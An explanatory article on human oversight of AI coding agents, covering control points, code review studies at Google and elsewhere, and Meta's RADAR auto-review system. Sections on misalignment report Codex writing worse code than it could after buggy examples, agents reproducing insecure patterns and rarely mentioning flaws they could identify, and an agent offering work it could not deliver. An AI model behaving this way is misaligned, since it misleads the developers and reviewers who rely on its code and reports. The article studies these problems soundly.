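# Human oversight of AI systems that write code

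## What code generators do and where people can control them

A code generator is an AI system that writes code from a description, an example or the surrounding code. Most code generators today are large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Many work as coding agents, which also edit files, run commands and call outside services. Human oversight covers what people do to keep the resulting software under their control, from choosing the code a model learns from to undoing a faulty edit after it reaches users.

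The volume of generated code makes human oversight hard. AI generates 75% of new code at Google, according to a company figure cited in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026). The measured share is lower in public projects. Amplifying (2026), which publishes a daily index of coding agents, sampled the 1,990 most recent proposed changes on public GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code. As of 1 December 2026, 17.8% of them had a visible agent mark. Developers can switch those marks off, as Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Much?*, so the true share is probably higher.

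### How a language model writes a program

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, a bracket or a run of spaces. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the function or file is complete. Training adjusts the model on a very large body of existing text so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next.

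Codex is a well-documented early code generator from OpenAI, and its descendants powered the first GitHub Copilot. To build Codex, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, further trained a general language model on 159 GB of Python from 54 million public repositories (a repository holds a project's files and their history). They evaluated it on 164 small hand-written problems, each with a description and a set of tests. A test is a short program that runs the code on a known input and compares the result with the right answer.

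Codex solved 28.8% of the problems at the first attempt, and a version with extra training on correct functions solved 37.7%. The researchers also let that second version make 100 attempts at each problem. It solved 77.5% when they kept an attempt that passed the tests, but only 44.5% when they kept the attempt that the model had rated most probable. Current models do far better on problems like these, but the results show that tests often found a correct program when the model's own probabilities did not.

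### Program synthesis, where correctness came first

An older line of research tried to build the checking into the writing. Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program from a statement of what it should do, and in its early form it went by way of proof. Manna and Waldinger (1978), in *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis*, give the whole-number square root as an example. The user writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do: for any whole number n that is zero or more, find a whole number z such that

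z² ≤ n < (z + 1)².

For n = 10 the answer is 3, because 9 ≤ 10 < 16. The specification gives no method for computing z. The system has to prove that a suitable z exists for every legal n, using a constructive proof, which shows how to find z. Manna and Waldinger laid the proof out as a table, with one column for known facts, one for goals and one for the piece of program built so far. Each deduction adds a row. When a goal reduces to "true" and the program beside it uses only operations that the programming language has, that program is finished, and it meets the specification because the proof produced it.

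Manna and Waldinger had no working implementation, and the approach ran into two obstacles that Gulwani, Polozov and Singh (2017) describe in their survey *Program Synthesis*. A complete formal specification was often as complicated as the program itself, and the number of possible programs grows exponentially with program length. In 2017, one of the best tools could explore a space of 10⁷⁹ programs, but finding an expert's version of MD5, a standard function for fingerprinting data, would have meant searching a space of 10⁵⁹⁴³.

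Researchers therefore turned to looser specifications, such as examples. Flash Fill, a feature of Microsoft Excel, can work from a single pair like "John Smith" and "Smith, J.", but millions of programs may fit that pair, and most of them do something the user didn't intend. Using examples thus weakened the guarantee before language models arrived. Using plain English requests removes what was left of it, because they contain nothing exact enough to prove a program against. Checking becomes a separate step after the code is written. That step can still be formal verification, a machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification, if somebody writes the specification.

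### From autocomplete to agents

GitHub released Copilot in June 2021 as an extension for code editors. As Sarkar, Gordon and colleagues explain in *What is it like to program with artificial intelligence?*, it drew on the code around the cursor and on related files in the project. It showed a suggested continuation in grey, which the programmer could accept by pressing Tab or ignore by typing on, so a person saw each suggestion before it entered the file. In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2023) observed 20 programmers and found that those who already knew what they wanted checked suggestions at a glance, by matching them against the pattern they expected. Those who were unsure how to proceed worked more slowly and checked more thoroughly, for instance by running the code.

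A coding agent runs the same kind of model in a loop, which Robbes and colleagues describe. A program around the model, which developers call the harness, sends it the task and a list of tools, such as reading a file or running a command. When the model's output contains a request for a tool, the harness may first ask the user for permission. It then runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop ends when the output indicates that the task is complete. An agent can compile its code, get an error message, edit the code and try again with nobody watching. Users decide how often the harness asks for permission, and some set it to approve every request. They may then see nothing until the agent hands over a finished change, which can run to hundreds of lines across many files.

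### The path of one change

Suppose customers of a web shop can't log in when their phone adds a space after their e-mail address. A developer describes the problem in an issue, which is GitHub's term for a task description, and assigns it to Copilot's coding agent. According to GitHub (2025), the agent works in its own cloud environment, where it explores the repository, edits the code and runs the project's tests and linter. A linter is a simple tool for static analysis, which means automatically inspecting code for faults without running it. Here the edit is one line that strips spaces from whatever the customer types, along with a new test for it.

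The agent submits the result as a change, a set of proposed edits to the shared codebase. GitHub calls this a pull request and Meta calls it a diff. The change then goes through code review, where a person or program other than the author inspects it. The reviewer can comment and have the agent revise its work. Under the rules in Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks*, the developer who asked for the change cannot approve it.

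GitHub also required a person to click a button before a project's automated workflows, which build and test the software, could run on an agent's change. It did this because those workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets, but the wait slowed work down. In March 2026 GitHub gave administrators a setting to skip the approval, while warning that the risk remained (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026).

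After a reviewer approves the change, a developer merges it into the shared codebase, and the shop releases it to production, the live system that customers use. The next morning a few long-standing customers can't log in. Years ago the shop saved their addresses with the space included, and the trimmed version no longer matches. No test covered that case, and the reviewer had no reason to think of it. The team reverts the change, undoing the merge, and releases the old code. That works because only code has changed. If the agent had also trimmed the addresses stored in the database, reverting the code would not have restored them, and the shop would have needed a backup.

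### Five points of control

People can intervene at five points, and the earliest comes long before anyone files the issue.

1. Training data. The model's developer decides which code the model learns from, and can filter out buggy or insecure examples. The choice also raises questions of ownership, because models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data (memorization), and open-source licenses, the terms on which published code may be reused, often require credit to the author.
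2. What the model may write. The developer can train the model to refuse some requests, such as those for attack software. It can also add a classifier, a second model that sorts requests or outputs into categories such as allowed and blocked.
3. What the agent may do. A sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files, networks and services a program can reach. An agent without access to the shop's customer database cannot damage it, whatever code it writes. Permission prompts belong here too.
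4. Acceptance of the change. Review, tests, static analysis and proof all serve this decision, along with rules about who may approve what.
5. Recovery afterward. This takes backups and a quick way to revert, and also somebody whose job it is to notice that customers can't log in.

The company that builds the model has most of the control over training data and limits on output. Its decisions affect every user at once, but it makes them without knowing the task. The team using the agent knows the task and controls permissions, acceptance and recovery, though much of that control takes working time. The web shop's bug would have passed both the company's controls and the sandbox, because code that trims a space is harmless in itself and the agent had permission to edit the login form.

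### Code that is worse than the model could write

The login bug is a quality problem, since the agent and the reviewer both missed a fact about old accounts. But a system can also write faulty code when it is able to write correct code, which makes oversight a question of alignment, or whether a system does what its users want. Chen and colleagues proposed a definition that can be tested in experiments. A model is misaligned if it produces B where the user would prefer A, even though it is capable of both producing A and telling when the user wants A. It counts as capable if a better prompt or a little extra training brings out the ability. A model that lacks the ability is incompetent rather than misaligned.

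Incompetence and misalignment need different remedies, because a stronger model should fix incompetence but may leave misalignment unchanged or make it worse. Chen and colleagues also warned that a very capable model trained to win users' approval might write harmful code that looks good even on careful inspection. Code review would be a weak defence against such code.

In 2021, they tested for a mild form of the problem. They wrote solutions to 30 of their test problems, each with one subtle bug, such as counting one step too far. The buggy code usually ran without errors but gave a wrong answer. They had Codex models of various sizes solve 158 problems. Before each problem, the prompt showed either three other problems with correct solutions, three with buggy solutions, or no examples. Some prompts also included a comment with an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code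 had bugs.

Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap widened as the models grew. The added comment helped a little. Codex's training explains the gap fairly well. The model had learned to continue text as its training data would, and in public code a file with three careless functions is likely to contain a fourth. Larger models are better at picking up patterns, including bad ones.

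Chen and colleagues thought it unlikely that the buggy prompts threw the model off merely by being unfamiliar, because GitHub is full of similar bugs. Their definition of misalignment requires that a model be able to tell that the user wants correct code, and they assumed, without testing it, that Codex could easily learn this. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Codex could have written better code than it did, but weaker evidence that it was misaligned by their full definition.

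Later studies found related effects using other methods. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, put the mistake into the program that the model had to finish, for example by changing a plus to a minus in its opening lines. One model's pass rate fell from 54.9% to 3.1%. Some of that drop is due to inability, since a program with a wrong opening can be hard to fix. But the same model scored 9.3% with no opening lines, so it would have done better by ignoring them.

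Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, gave seven models the code leading up to a line that had once contained a bug in a real Java project. They added no mistakes to the code and asked the models to continue it. On average, 44.44% of the bugs the models produced were identical to the historical one. The more likely cause is that the models had memorized the old faulty version, so the problem lies more in the training data than in the context.

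Codex's behaviour persists in modern agents, even though Codex in 2021 was a text predictor with little training in following instructions. Sun and colleagues gave five current agents 20 programming tasks in real C and C++ projects, each in two versions that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. With insecure code nearby, the share of working solutions free of the flaw under test was on average 35.4 percentage points lower. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it dropped from 91.0% to 42.0%. In a separate set of 96 web tasks, where the agents did not need the neighbouring code, the average drop from insecure neighbouring code was only 3.4 points compared with having none.

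The 91.0% does not by itself prove that the agent could have avoided the flaw unaided, because it could have copied the pattern of the secure code nearby. Better evidence is that GPT-5.6 Sol's score amid insecure code rose from 42.0% to 68.0% when the researchers added one general sentence asking for good security practice, with no information about the flaw. After three of the agents wrote flawed solutions, the researchers also asked each one whether its code contained any bugs, and the agents identified the exact flaw in 69.9% of cases.

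The 35.4-point figure is not an estimate for everyday programming, because the sample was only twenty tasks and the researchers picked ones with similar code elsewhere in the project. Teams also often want new code to match the old, but they would presumably still want to hear about a security hole, and the agents seldom mentioned one unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 did so most often, in the closing messages of 11.8% of its flawed solutions, and three of the five agents never did. Sun and colleagues suggest adding a review step after the agent finishes writing, though by their numbers it would still miss about three flaws in ten.

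## How AI-written code fared under ordinary review at Google

Sun and colleagues tested agents on prepared tasks, with no colleague reviewing the results. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google, examines 3.52 million changes merged at the company from April 2025 to April 2026. Over that year, the AI-written share of code rose from 29% to 69% across the main programming languages. Most of the paper's comparisons cover C++, a language common in software that has to run fast, where the share rose from 29% to 63%. The paper leaves out code that bypasses the company's usual checks, so the results describe AI-written code that went through ordinary builds, tests and human review.

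### Recording authorship byte by byte

Google's programming tools logged whether a person typed each changed byte (roughly one character of code) or an AI feature, such as autocomplete, chat or an agent, produced it. Developers often rework generated text before they merge it, so Tran and colleagues carried these records over to the final version of each file. If autocomplete wrote 30 of the 40 characters in a line, the line's AI share is 75%. When a static analysis tool flags that line, 75% of the warning counts toward AI-written code and the rest toward human-written code.

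Researchers elsewhere usually have to work out afterward whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Programs that try to detect AI-written code do poorly on models and settings they were not built for. In a 2024 laboratory experiment described in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), 28 developers could not reliably recognize machine-generated code. Labels on changes help where developers leave them on, but a label covers the whole change even if a person rewrote half of it. The byte record avoids most of these problems, though it would still miss an idea that a developer got from a chatbot and typed in by hand.

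### More trouble before merging, fewer reverts after it

The table shows how AI-written C++ changes compared with human-written ones at Google.

| Outcome | AI-written relative to human-written |
|---|---|
| Blocking review threads | 1.92 times |
| All review comments | 1.39 times |
| Rounds of review | 1.24 times |
| Time to merge | 1.19 times |
| Build failures | about 1.3 times |
| Sanitizer findings | about 1.3 times |
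| Reverts | about 0.9 times |

A blocking thread is a reviewer's objection that the author has to resolve before merging. A sanitizer checks a program while it runs and reports errors such as the use of memory the program has already freed. In their summary, Tran and colleagues call the build failure rates "comparable", which is hard to reconcile with their own figure of 1.3.

Static analysis results were less unfavorable to AI-written code. Per thousand lines, it had 0.94 times as many correctness and safety warnings as human-written code, and 1.23 times as many efficiency warnings. Most of the extra efficiency warnings came from two narrow kinds of problem: needless copying of data and untidy dependencies between files. The researchers counted warnings per line but sanitizer findings per change, and the AI-written changes were much longer, so the lower rate of safety warnings can be consistent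 with the extra sanitizer findings. Static analysis also finds only the faults it has rules for.

The researchers then tracked individual functions in production. Over the year, processor use grew to about 1.31 times its starting level for mostly AI-written functions and 1.25 times for mostly human-written ones, a gap of roughly 5%. Memory use grew to nearly 1.36 times and 1.25 times respectively, a gap of roughly 8%. These figures compare two groups of functions and don't measure the change in Google's total computing bill. Resource use probably grew more in the AI-written code because it contained about twice as many loops and relied less on shared libraries, which specialists have already tuned for speed. Reviewers can easily miss this kind of inefficiency because the code still gives the right answer, even if a loop copies a list more often than it needs to.

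Tran and colleagues found no clear correlation between how long reviewers spent, or how many rounds they took, and whether inefficient AI-written code survived. They conclude that reviewers struggle to catch such faults however deeply they look, but the evidence does not establish this. Difficult changes may get longer reviews and also contain more inefficient code, which would hide any benefit from the extra effort.

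Feedback to the model worked somewhat better. In a separate test, a coding agent rewrote 50 functions, and adding advice about specific kinds of inefficiency cut the average number of warnings from 1.26 to 1.12. Each rewrite scored 1 if it ran more efficiently than the original, 0.5 if it was equally efficient and 0 if it was less efficient. The average score rose from 0.294 to 0.385 with the advice, but less efficient rewrites still outnumbered more efficient ones.

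### Longer changes draw more comments

The median AI-written C++ change was 89 lines long, compared with 33 for the median human-written one. AI-written changes also touched more files and contained a larger proportion of new code, so reviewers had more to object to. The AI-written changes drew 1.39 times as many comments but were about 2.7 times as long, so they drew roughly half as many comments per line. The code may have needed less correction, or reviewers may have read long changes less closely.

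Tran and colleagues describe a method for comparing changes of similar size, month and team, but they call the published review ratios unadjusted. The ratio of 1.92 is therefore a fair measure of the extra work that AI-written changes brought to reviewers, but a poor one of how much worse the code was.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study at another company, does adjust for the length of changes, and it compares changes by the same developer in the same month. It covers 196,212 changes by 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm, whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output of merged changes. After the mandate, changes with the company's AI label drew about 9% more human comments than other changes and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging, but they did not go through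 more rounds of review. Much of the 39% excess in comments at Google may therefore come from the size of the changes, although the two companies differ in many other ways.

Both studies are observational. Developers chose which work to give to an AI, and they may have kept the risky jobs for themselves or handed over the tedious ones. The comparison group at Google also changed during the year. By the end, human-written code was the code people still preferred to write themselves, which probably included many small fixes.

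The Google figures also combine several generations of models, from autocomplete to agents. The data did not show which model was used, so Tran and colleagues could not tell whether older ones caused most of the problems. Developers were also learning to write better prompts during the same months. For both reasons, the ratios may make the tools that Google's engineers use now look worse than they are.

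### What a low revert rate can show

A change is reverted only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides that undoing the change is the best remedy. Google's ratio of 0.9 is decent evidence that AI-written changes did not often cause sudden, obvious breakage once they had passed the checks. It is much weaker evidence about the code as the model first wrote it, because failed builds and blocking comments had already stopped or corrected some of the worst of it.

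Damage that builds slowly rarely leads to a revert. A team is unlikely to undo a working feature because one function uses 5% more processor time. Teams may also fix a faulty change with another change instead of reverting it, especially if newer code already depends on it. If the web shop's login bug had affected only people who shop once a year, the team might have found it months later and patched it, leaving the revert count at zero.

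The firm that He and colleagues studied gives another reason for caution. The share of changes with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The number of reverts per developer rose by about 1.4 times, but the number of changes rose faster, so reverts fell slightly as a share of all changes. Perhaps the lost reviews had caught few serious faults, or perhaps the AI reviewers that the company added caught them instead. Reverts may also not measure what human reviewers used to contribute.

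The researchers also looked at what developers did in the two weeks after merging an AI-labelled change. The developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they cannot rule out problems that emerge more slowly.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traces known bugs back to the changes that introduced them. Agent-written and human-written changes introduced these bugs at similar rates, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. This is better evidence than reverts because it includes bugs that developers fixed later, though it still leaves out bugs that nobody has found.

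### Review in open-source projects

Google puts its changes through a central review process, but an open-source maintainer can often merge a change without one. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written changes in popular GitHub projects. Another 23% had comments only from AI agents, and a person visibly took part in the remaining 16%.

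Someone may have read some of the 61%, since a maintainer can inspect a change and merge it without writing anything. Duma and colleagues could not distinguish such silent approval from no review at all. AI authorship does not explain the low rate of human participation. In projects that had both kinds of change, people took part in 30.1% of the agent-written ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones.

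The content of the comments differed far more. In the same projects, 26% of human comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on human-written changes. A person who gives such an instruction has seen the failure but may not have read the code. The researchers classed 66% of human comments on agent-written changes as human review, but that category includes "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), so the share that judged the code must be smaller.

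Conversations about agent-written code were also longer and less productive. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects, each attached to a block of code. Only 6,519 began with a person commenting on an agent's code. Most of the rest came from AI reviewers or concerned human-written code. Those 6,519 had 11.8% more comments on average than people's reviews of each other's code.

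For agent-written code, a related edit followed the reviewer's opening comments without further discussion with the agent in 17.5% of cases, compared with 47.6% for human-written code. In one 16-turn exchange, an agent offered to move part of its work into a separate change, but when the reviewer asked where it was, the agent replied that it could not create one. Questions about the reasons behind the code made up 17% of reviewers' opening comments to agents and 31% of those to people.

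Review habits may have improved since the first months of agent use. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) report that over half of merged agent-written changes had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, the share had fallen close to the 14% typical of human-written changes. However, the developer who started the agent was the only person who examined the code for 40.1% of agent-written changes. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%.

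If that developer counts as an independent reviewer, agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones; if not, they get less. Microsoft's rule for Copilot's agent treats the developer as an author. This seems right for oversight, because the developer knows what the code should do but is badly placed to notice that the request itself was a mistake.

### How well reviewers catch faults

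To measure what reviewers miss, researchers have to run an experiment in which they know where the faults are, because review records contain only what reviewers wrote. Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, gave 385 participants a change to review, along with a proposed revision that they could accept or reject. The revision was either correct or incorrect, the code was simple or complex, and a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI.

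Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect. Because the researchers controlled the code's complexity, this is good evidence that complexity weakens review. But the result is a difference between conditions, not a general measure of how often reviewers catch faults in AI-written code. Deciding whether to accept a single suggested edit is also easier than checking an agent's change across several files.

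Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 software professionals as they read four Python files with planted faults. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Participants looked at those passages for longer, up to 60% longer where the code was more complex. Their eyes still moved in jumps of about the same length, which the researchers use as a measure of thoroughness.

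Khojah and colleagues did not count the faults participants found, so it is unknown whether the extra time helped. It may have, since an earlier eye-tracking study they cite linked longer looks at buggy code to finding more bugs. An AI label may make people somewhat more attentive, but neither experiment showed that it leads to better decisions.

Developers say they are stricter with AI-written changes. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that 43.9% would block an AI-written change if they still had doubts about it, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. Reviewers also relied more on their own reasoning to check AI-written code, with 55.2% saying that reasoning through the critical cases was sufficient evidence to approve an AI-written change, compared with 28.5% for a human-written one. Such reasoning takes time. These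 answers are self-reported, so they may not match what reviewers actually do.

A smaller survey, *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), covered habits before the review stage. Only 25.0% of respondents said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it, and 99.1% had at least once accepted code that turned out to contain a subtle bug. Roughly one in ten respondents with up to seven years of experience said they read every line, compared with about half of those with eight or more. The people who most often accepted code because it looked right also reported more subtle bugs. The survey didn't measure a bug rate per change, and programmers accepted subtle bugs from colleagues before AI, but the results suggest that many AI-written changes reach the reviewer before anyone has read them in full.

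### Reading speed as a limit

Khojah and colleagues allowed their participants up to 10 minutes for a file of about 77 lines. At that pace, the median human-written C++ change at Google would take about 4 minutes to read and the median AI-written one about 12, however quickly the code was generated. These are rough estimates, because 10 minutes was a time limit and the researchers had simplified the files so that each made sense alone. Reviewers of real changes often have to look at other files too, which takes longer.

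The firm that He and colleagues studied ran into this limit. By April 2026 its developers were producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. The median change had also grown from 35 lines to 61, so each reviewer may have had about 3.5 times as many lines to read.

The median reviewer continued to leave written comments on about three changes a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. The share of changes with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers made up much of the difference, as the share of changes they reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. Late in the period, the company also began to approve some changes automatically.

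It is hard to believe that people read three or four times as much code with the same care and found nothing more to say about it, though an approval without a comment can follow a careful reading. The company gave everyone an unusually strong reason to approve quickly, because it had no limit on AI spending and a public target that counted merged changes. Other firms may feel this pressure later or less strongly. He and colleagues advise them to set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside those for output, decide in advance which changes may be merged without human review, and track the code that people no longer read.

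## How Meta lets software approve low-risk changes

Meta has decided in advance which changes its software may merge without human review, as He and colleagues advise. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026), by Adams, Banga and colleagues, describes the company's RADAR system (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which merges changes that pass a series of automatic checks and sends the rest to people. Over the previous year, the number of changes per developer had risen by 51%, mostly because of AI agents, and the changes that people merged had doubled in length. Reviewers were falling behind, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

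### Sorting changes by author

RADAR first checks whether a person or a program wrote a change. Some programs are fixed scripts that make the same edit everywhere, such as replacing an outdated function call. After people vet such a script once, RADAR accepts its changes without examining each one. Other programs call a language model, so their output varies and each change needs its own check.

Meta also has a coding agent called RACER for routine upkeep, such as deleting unused code. It works from runbooks, which are prepared prompts that each cover one type of task. At the time of the study, it was merging about 3,000 changes a week, 59% of them without human revisions.

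The table shows the usual conditions for each source. The percentages refer to a risk score that ranks changes from safest to riskiest.

| Source of the change | Risk score must be among | Language-model review | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | no limit | no | People approve the script |
| Script using a language model | the safest 20% | yes | People approve its configuration |
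| RACER runbook | the safest 20%, or 50% if on an approved list | yes | Clean record, daily cap, blocklist |
| Person | the safest 5% | yes | Suitable role, experience and on-call duty |

People face a tighter limit than runbooks, probably because a runbook repeats one narrow job and Meta can judge it by its record. Each organization within Meta can adjust the limits. One has loosened its limit for program-written changes so far that the score hardly matters, and relies on the language-model reviewer instead.

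### Track records, daily caps and blocklists

A runbook qualifies only if its changes caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and people rarely reverted or rejected them. An incident is a serious failure, such as the loss of a core function or a privacy or billing problem. The runbook must also have merged a minimum number of changes, so a new one cannot qualify simply because it has no history. If two runbooks make identical edits and one has a history of reverts, RADAR blocks the one with the reverts and lets the other proceed.

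Each runbook also has a daily cap, from 10 changes up to 2,000 for those with a long safe record. The cap limits how much damage a faulty runbook can do before somebody notices. A blocklist permanently excludes certain runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas. RADAR also excludes runbooks with words such as "test" in their names, to keep people in charge of the company's testing code, because a mistake there could weaken the checks on everything else.

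### The checks on each change

RADAR first applies fixed rules that exclude open-source code, code that falls under a US law on financial reporting, and anything that already requires extra reviewers. For human-written changes, the rules also exclude drafts, changes that a reviewer has rejected, and certain files and phrases. RADAR then compares the change's risk score with the limit for its source.

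Next, a language model reads the code and sorts the edits into categories. Safe categories include deleting unused code, reorganizing code without changing its behavior, and adding comments, logging or tests. Signs of risk include logic errors, slow code, exposed passwords and large structural changes. RADAR accepts the change only if every edit falls into a safe category and the model's confidence is at least 8 out of 10. If the model finds any sign of risk, RADAR sends the change to a person. Adams and colleagues do not report how often the model is right at that confidence level.

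The last stage is deterministic validation, meaning automatic checks that do not depend on a model's judgment. A program-written change that passes everything merges after a delay, during which a person can reject it. A human author whose change passes can merge it immediately and have a colleague review it afterward. If the change also meets a stricter set of criteria, RADAR waives the later review. The author can always ask for a human reviewer instead.

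### How much a risk score catches

Meta first used the score to relax code freezes, periods such as the holiday shopping season when it blocked changes to avoid outages. Meta (2025) reports that during one event in 2024, it used the score to let through more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have stopped, with minimal impact on production.

The earliest version, which Abreu, Murali and colleagues describe in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024), was a statistical formula that used about a dozen facts, such as the number of files in the change, the author's experience and whether the same file had been involved in an earlier incident. It could not read the code, so it might flag a change that only added comments. The researchers then trained language models on past changes, each labelled 1 if it had caused an incident and 0 if not. The score for a new change is the probability the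 model assigns to the label 1.

Adams and colleagues illustrate the score's purpose with an example in which flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 100 out of 100,000 changes were harmful, flagging 10,000 changes would catch 60 of the harmful ones.

| Group | Changes | Harmful changes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 60 | 1 in 167 |
| Not flagged | 90,000 | 40 | 1 in 2,250 |

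A flagged change is 13.5 times as likely to be harmful as an unflagged one, so it makes sense to focus reviewers' time on the flagged group, even though 9,940 of its changes are harmless. But the 90,000 unflagged changes include 40 harmful ones, and the company would need another way to catch them if it stopped reviewing that group. RADAR therefore adds further checks and sets a much stricter limit than excluding the riskiest tenth of changes.

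The measured results in 2024 were weaker than this illustration. Abreu and colleagues tested their models on 181,052 changes from one part of Meta, of which 305 (0.17%) had caused incidents. When flagging the riskiest 10% of changes, the best model caught 42% of the harmful ones and the old formula caught 28%. When flagging the riskiest half, the best model caught 88.5%, leaving about 35 harmful changes in the safer half, or 1 in 2,600. The current score may well be better.

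Even a stricter limit may let some risky changes through. Meta's normal process includes human review, so a score trained on past incidents predicts only the harm that reviewers did not prevent. If reviewers reliably caught a certain mistake, it caused no incidents, and the training data would not show that such changes are risky. Once people stop reviewing them, the mistake can reach production unless the language-model reviewer or a test catches it.

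### One third of the reverts, one fiftieth of the incidents

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, handling up to 25,000 a day. Adams and colleagues report one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the incident rate of other changes.

These ratios do not show that machine review is safer than human review, because RADAR selects the safest changes and leaves the hard ones to people. In the 2024 data, the half of changes that the score rated safer had about one eighth the incident rate of the other half, purely because of how the score sorted them. RADAR also excludes any change with a sign of risk, and deleting unused code rarely causes an outage whoever reviews it. The ratios are good evidence that Meta can identify a large group of safe changes, but they don't show whether human reviewers would have caught more faults in that group.

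Meta's counting method may also make RADAR look safer than it is. The paper gives reverts and incidents as a share of all the changes RADAR reviewed, including those it did not merge. Some of those changes may never have been merged, and an unmerged change cannot be reverted. If the rates for other changes count only merged ones, RADAR's true revert rate could be as high as about half that of other changes, and its incident rate as high as about one thirty-first. The difference in incidents would still be large.

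A footnote more directly addresses what human review would have added. Domain experts examined every incident and apparently judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them, though the footnote's wording is awkward. They judged this in hindsight, but their judgment concerns the same changes.

Meta also relaxed the main risk limit during the rollout, from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues conclude that this let RADAR approve more changes without making the results less safe. But they give an approval rate only for the later period (60.31%), and their revert and incident ratios cover all the reviewed changes together. Without separate figures for before and after, readers cannot check whether the approval rate rose or whether the results stayed as safe.

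### Selection in other comparisons of review

Selection can also make machine review look worse than it is. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) studied open-source changes that had received comments but no formal decision. Projects merged 45% of the changes that only AI reviewers had commented on, compared with 68% of those that only people had commented on. Poor AI feedback may have contributed, but maintainers are also more likely to comment on a change they already want. A change that nobody cares about may get an automatic comment and then stay open until someone closes it.

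People also choose which changes to leave unreviewed. In the open-source projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied, 69% of agent-written changes to tests had no human review, compared with 25% of agent-written bug fixes. If the unreviewed changes caused fewer problems, the type of change could explain it.

An older study of the Chrome browser and Qt, a toolkit for building applications, shows the opposite pattern (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020, *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*). Changes merged without discussion tended to be in files with many earlier bugs, and those files went on to have more bugs. A simple comparison would have suggested that the lack of discussion was to blame. When the researchers modelled how these factors were related, they found no direct link between their measures of review and later bugs. Two of the researchers, Peter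 Rigby and Audris Mockus, also worked on the RADAR paper.

One partial remedy is to also measure an outcome that the suspected cause should not affect. He and colleagues compared bug fixes with new features in this way. In the week after an AI-labelled change, fixes were 5.3 percentage points more likely than after other changes, but new features were also 4.8 points more likely, so most of the difference in fixes probably reflects busier developers.

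Random assignment deals with the problem more directly. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues randomly divided 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5% at Meta into two groups. One group went through normal review. For the other, the system added a recommended reviewer and warned the change's author if they tried to merge it without a suitable reviewer's approval. The author could dismiss the warning by giving a reason.

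With the extra step, authors abandoned 13% more changes, and 9.6% more ended up below the high-risk line. The time from submission to merging rose by only 0.45%. The extra step was assigned at random, so it very likely caused these differences. It is less certain that the step prevented incidents, because the researchers did not measure them and used the risk score both to select the changes and to judge the improvement.

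Meta could run a similar trial on RADAR by sending a random half of the changes that pass every check to a human reviewer as well. Incidents among such changes are rare, so the trial would have to be very large, but RADAR handles enough changes to make it feasible.

### What "over 330%" means

Adams and colleagues also report that RADAR cut the median time from submitting a change to closing it by "over 330%". A time cannot fall by more than 100%, which would bring it to zero. The paper gives no times in hours, so the figure has two plausible readings:

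- Human-reviewed changes took 330% longer than RADAR's, or 4.3 times as long. The reduction is then 1 − 1/4.3, or about 77%.
- Human-reviewed changes took 3.3 times as long. The reduction is then 1 − 1/3.3, or about 70%.

DX, a company that studies developer productivity, uses the second reading in its newsletter. Under either reading, RADAR's changes took roughly a quarter to a third of the time.

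The median time spent in review, including the wait for a reviewer, fell by only 35%. Review is part of the total time, so faster review could explain at most half of the saving for a change that matched both medians. The two medians may come from different changes, but RADAR's changes probably also finished faster because they were simple.

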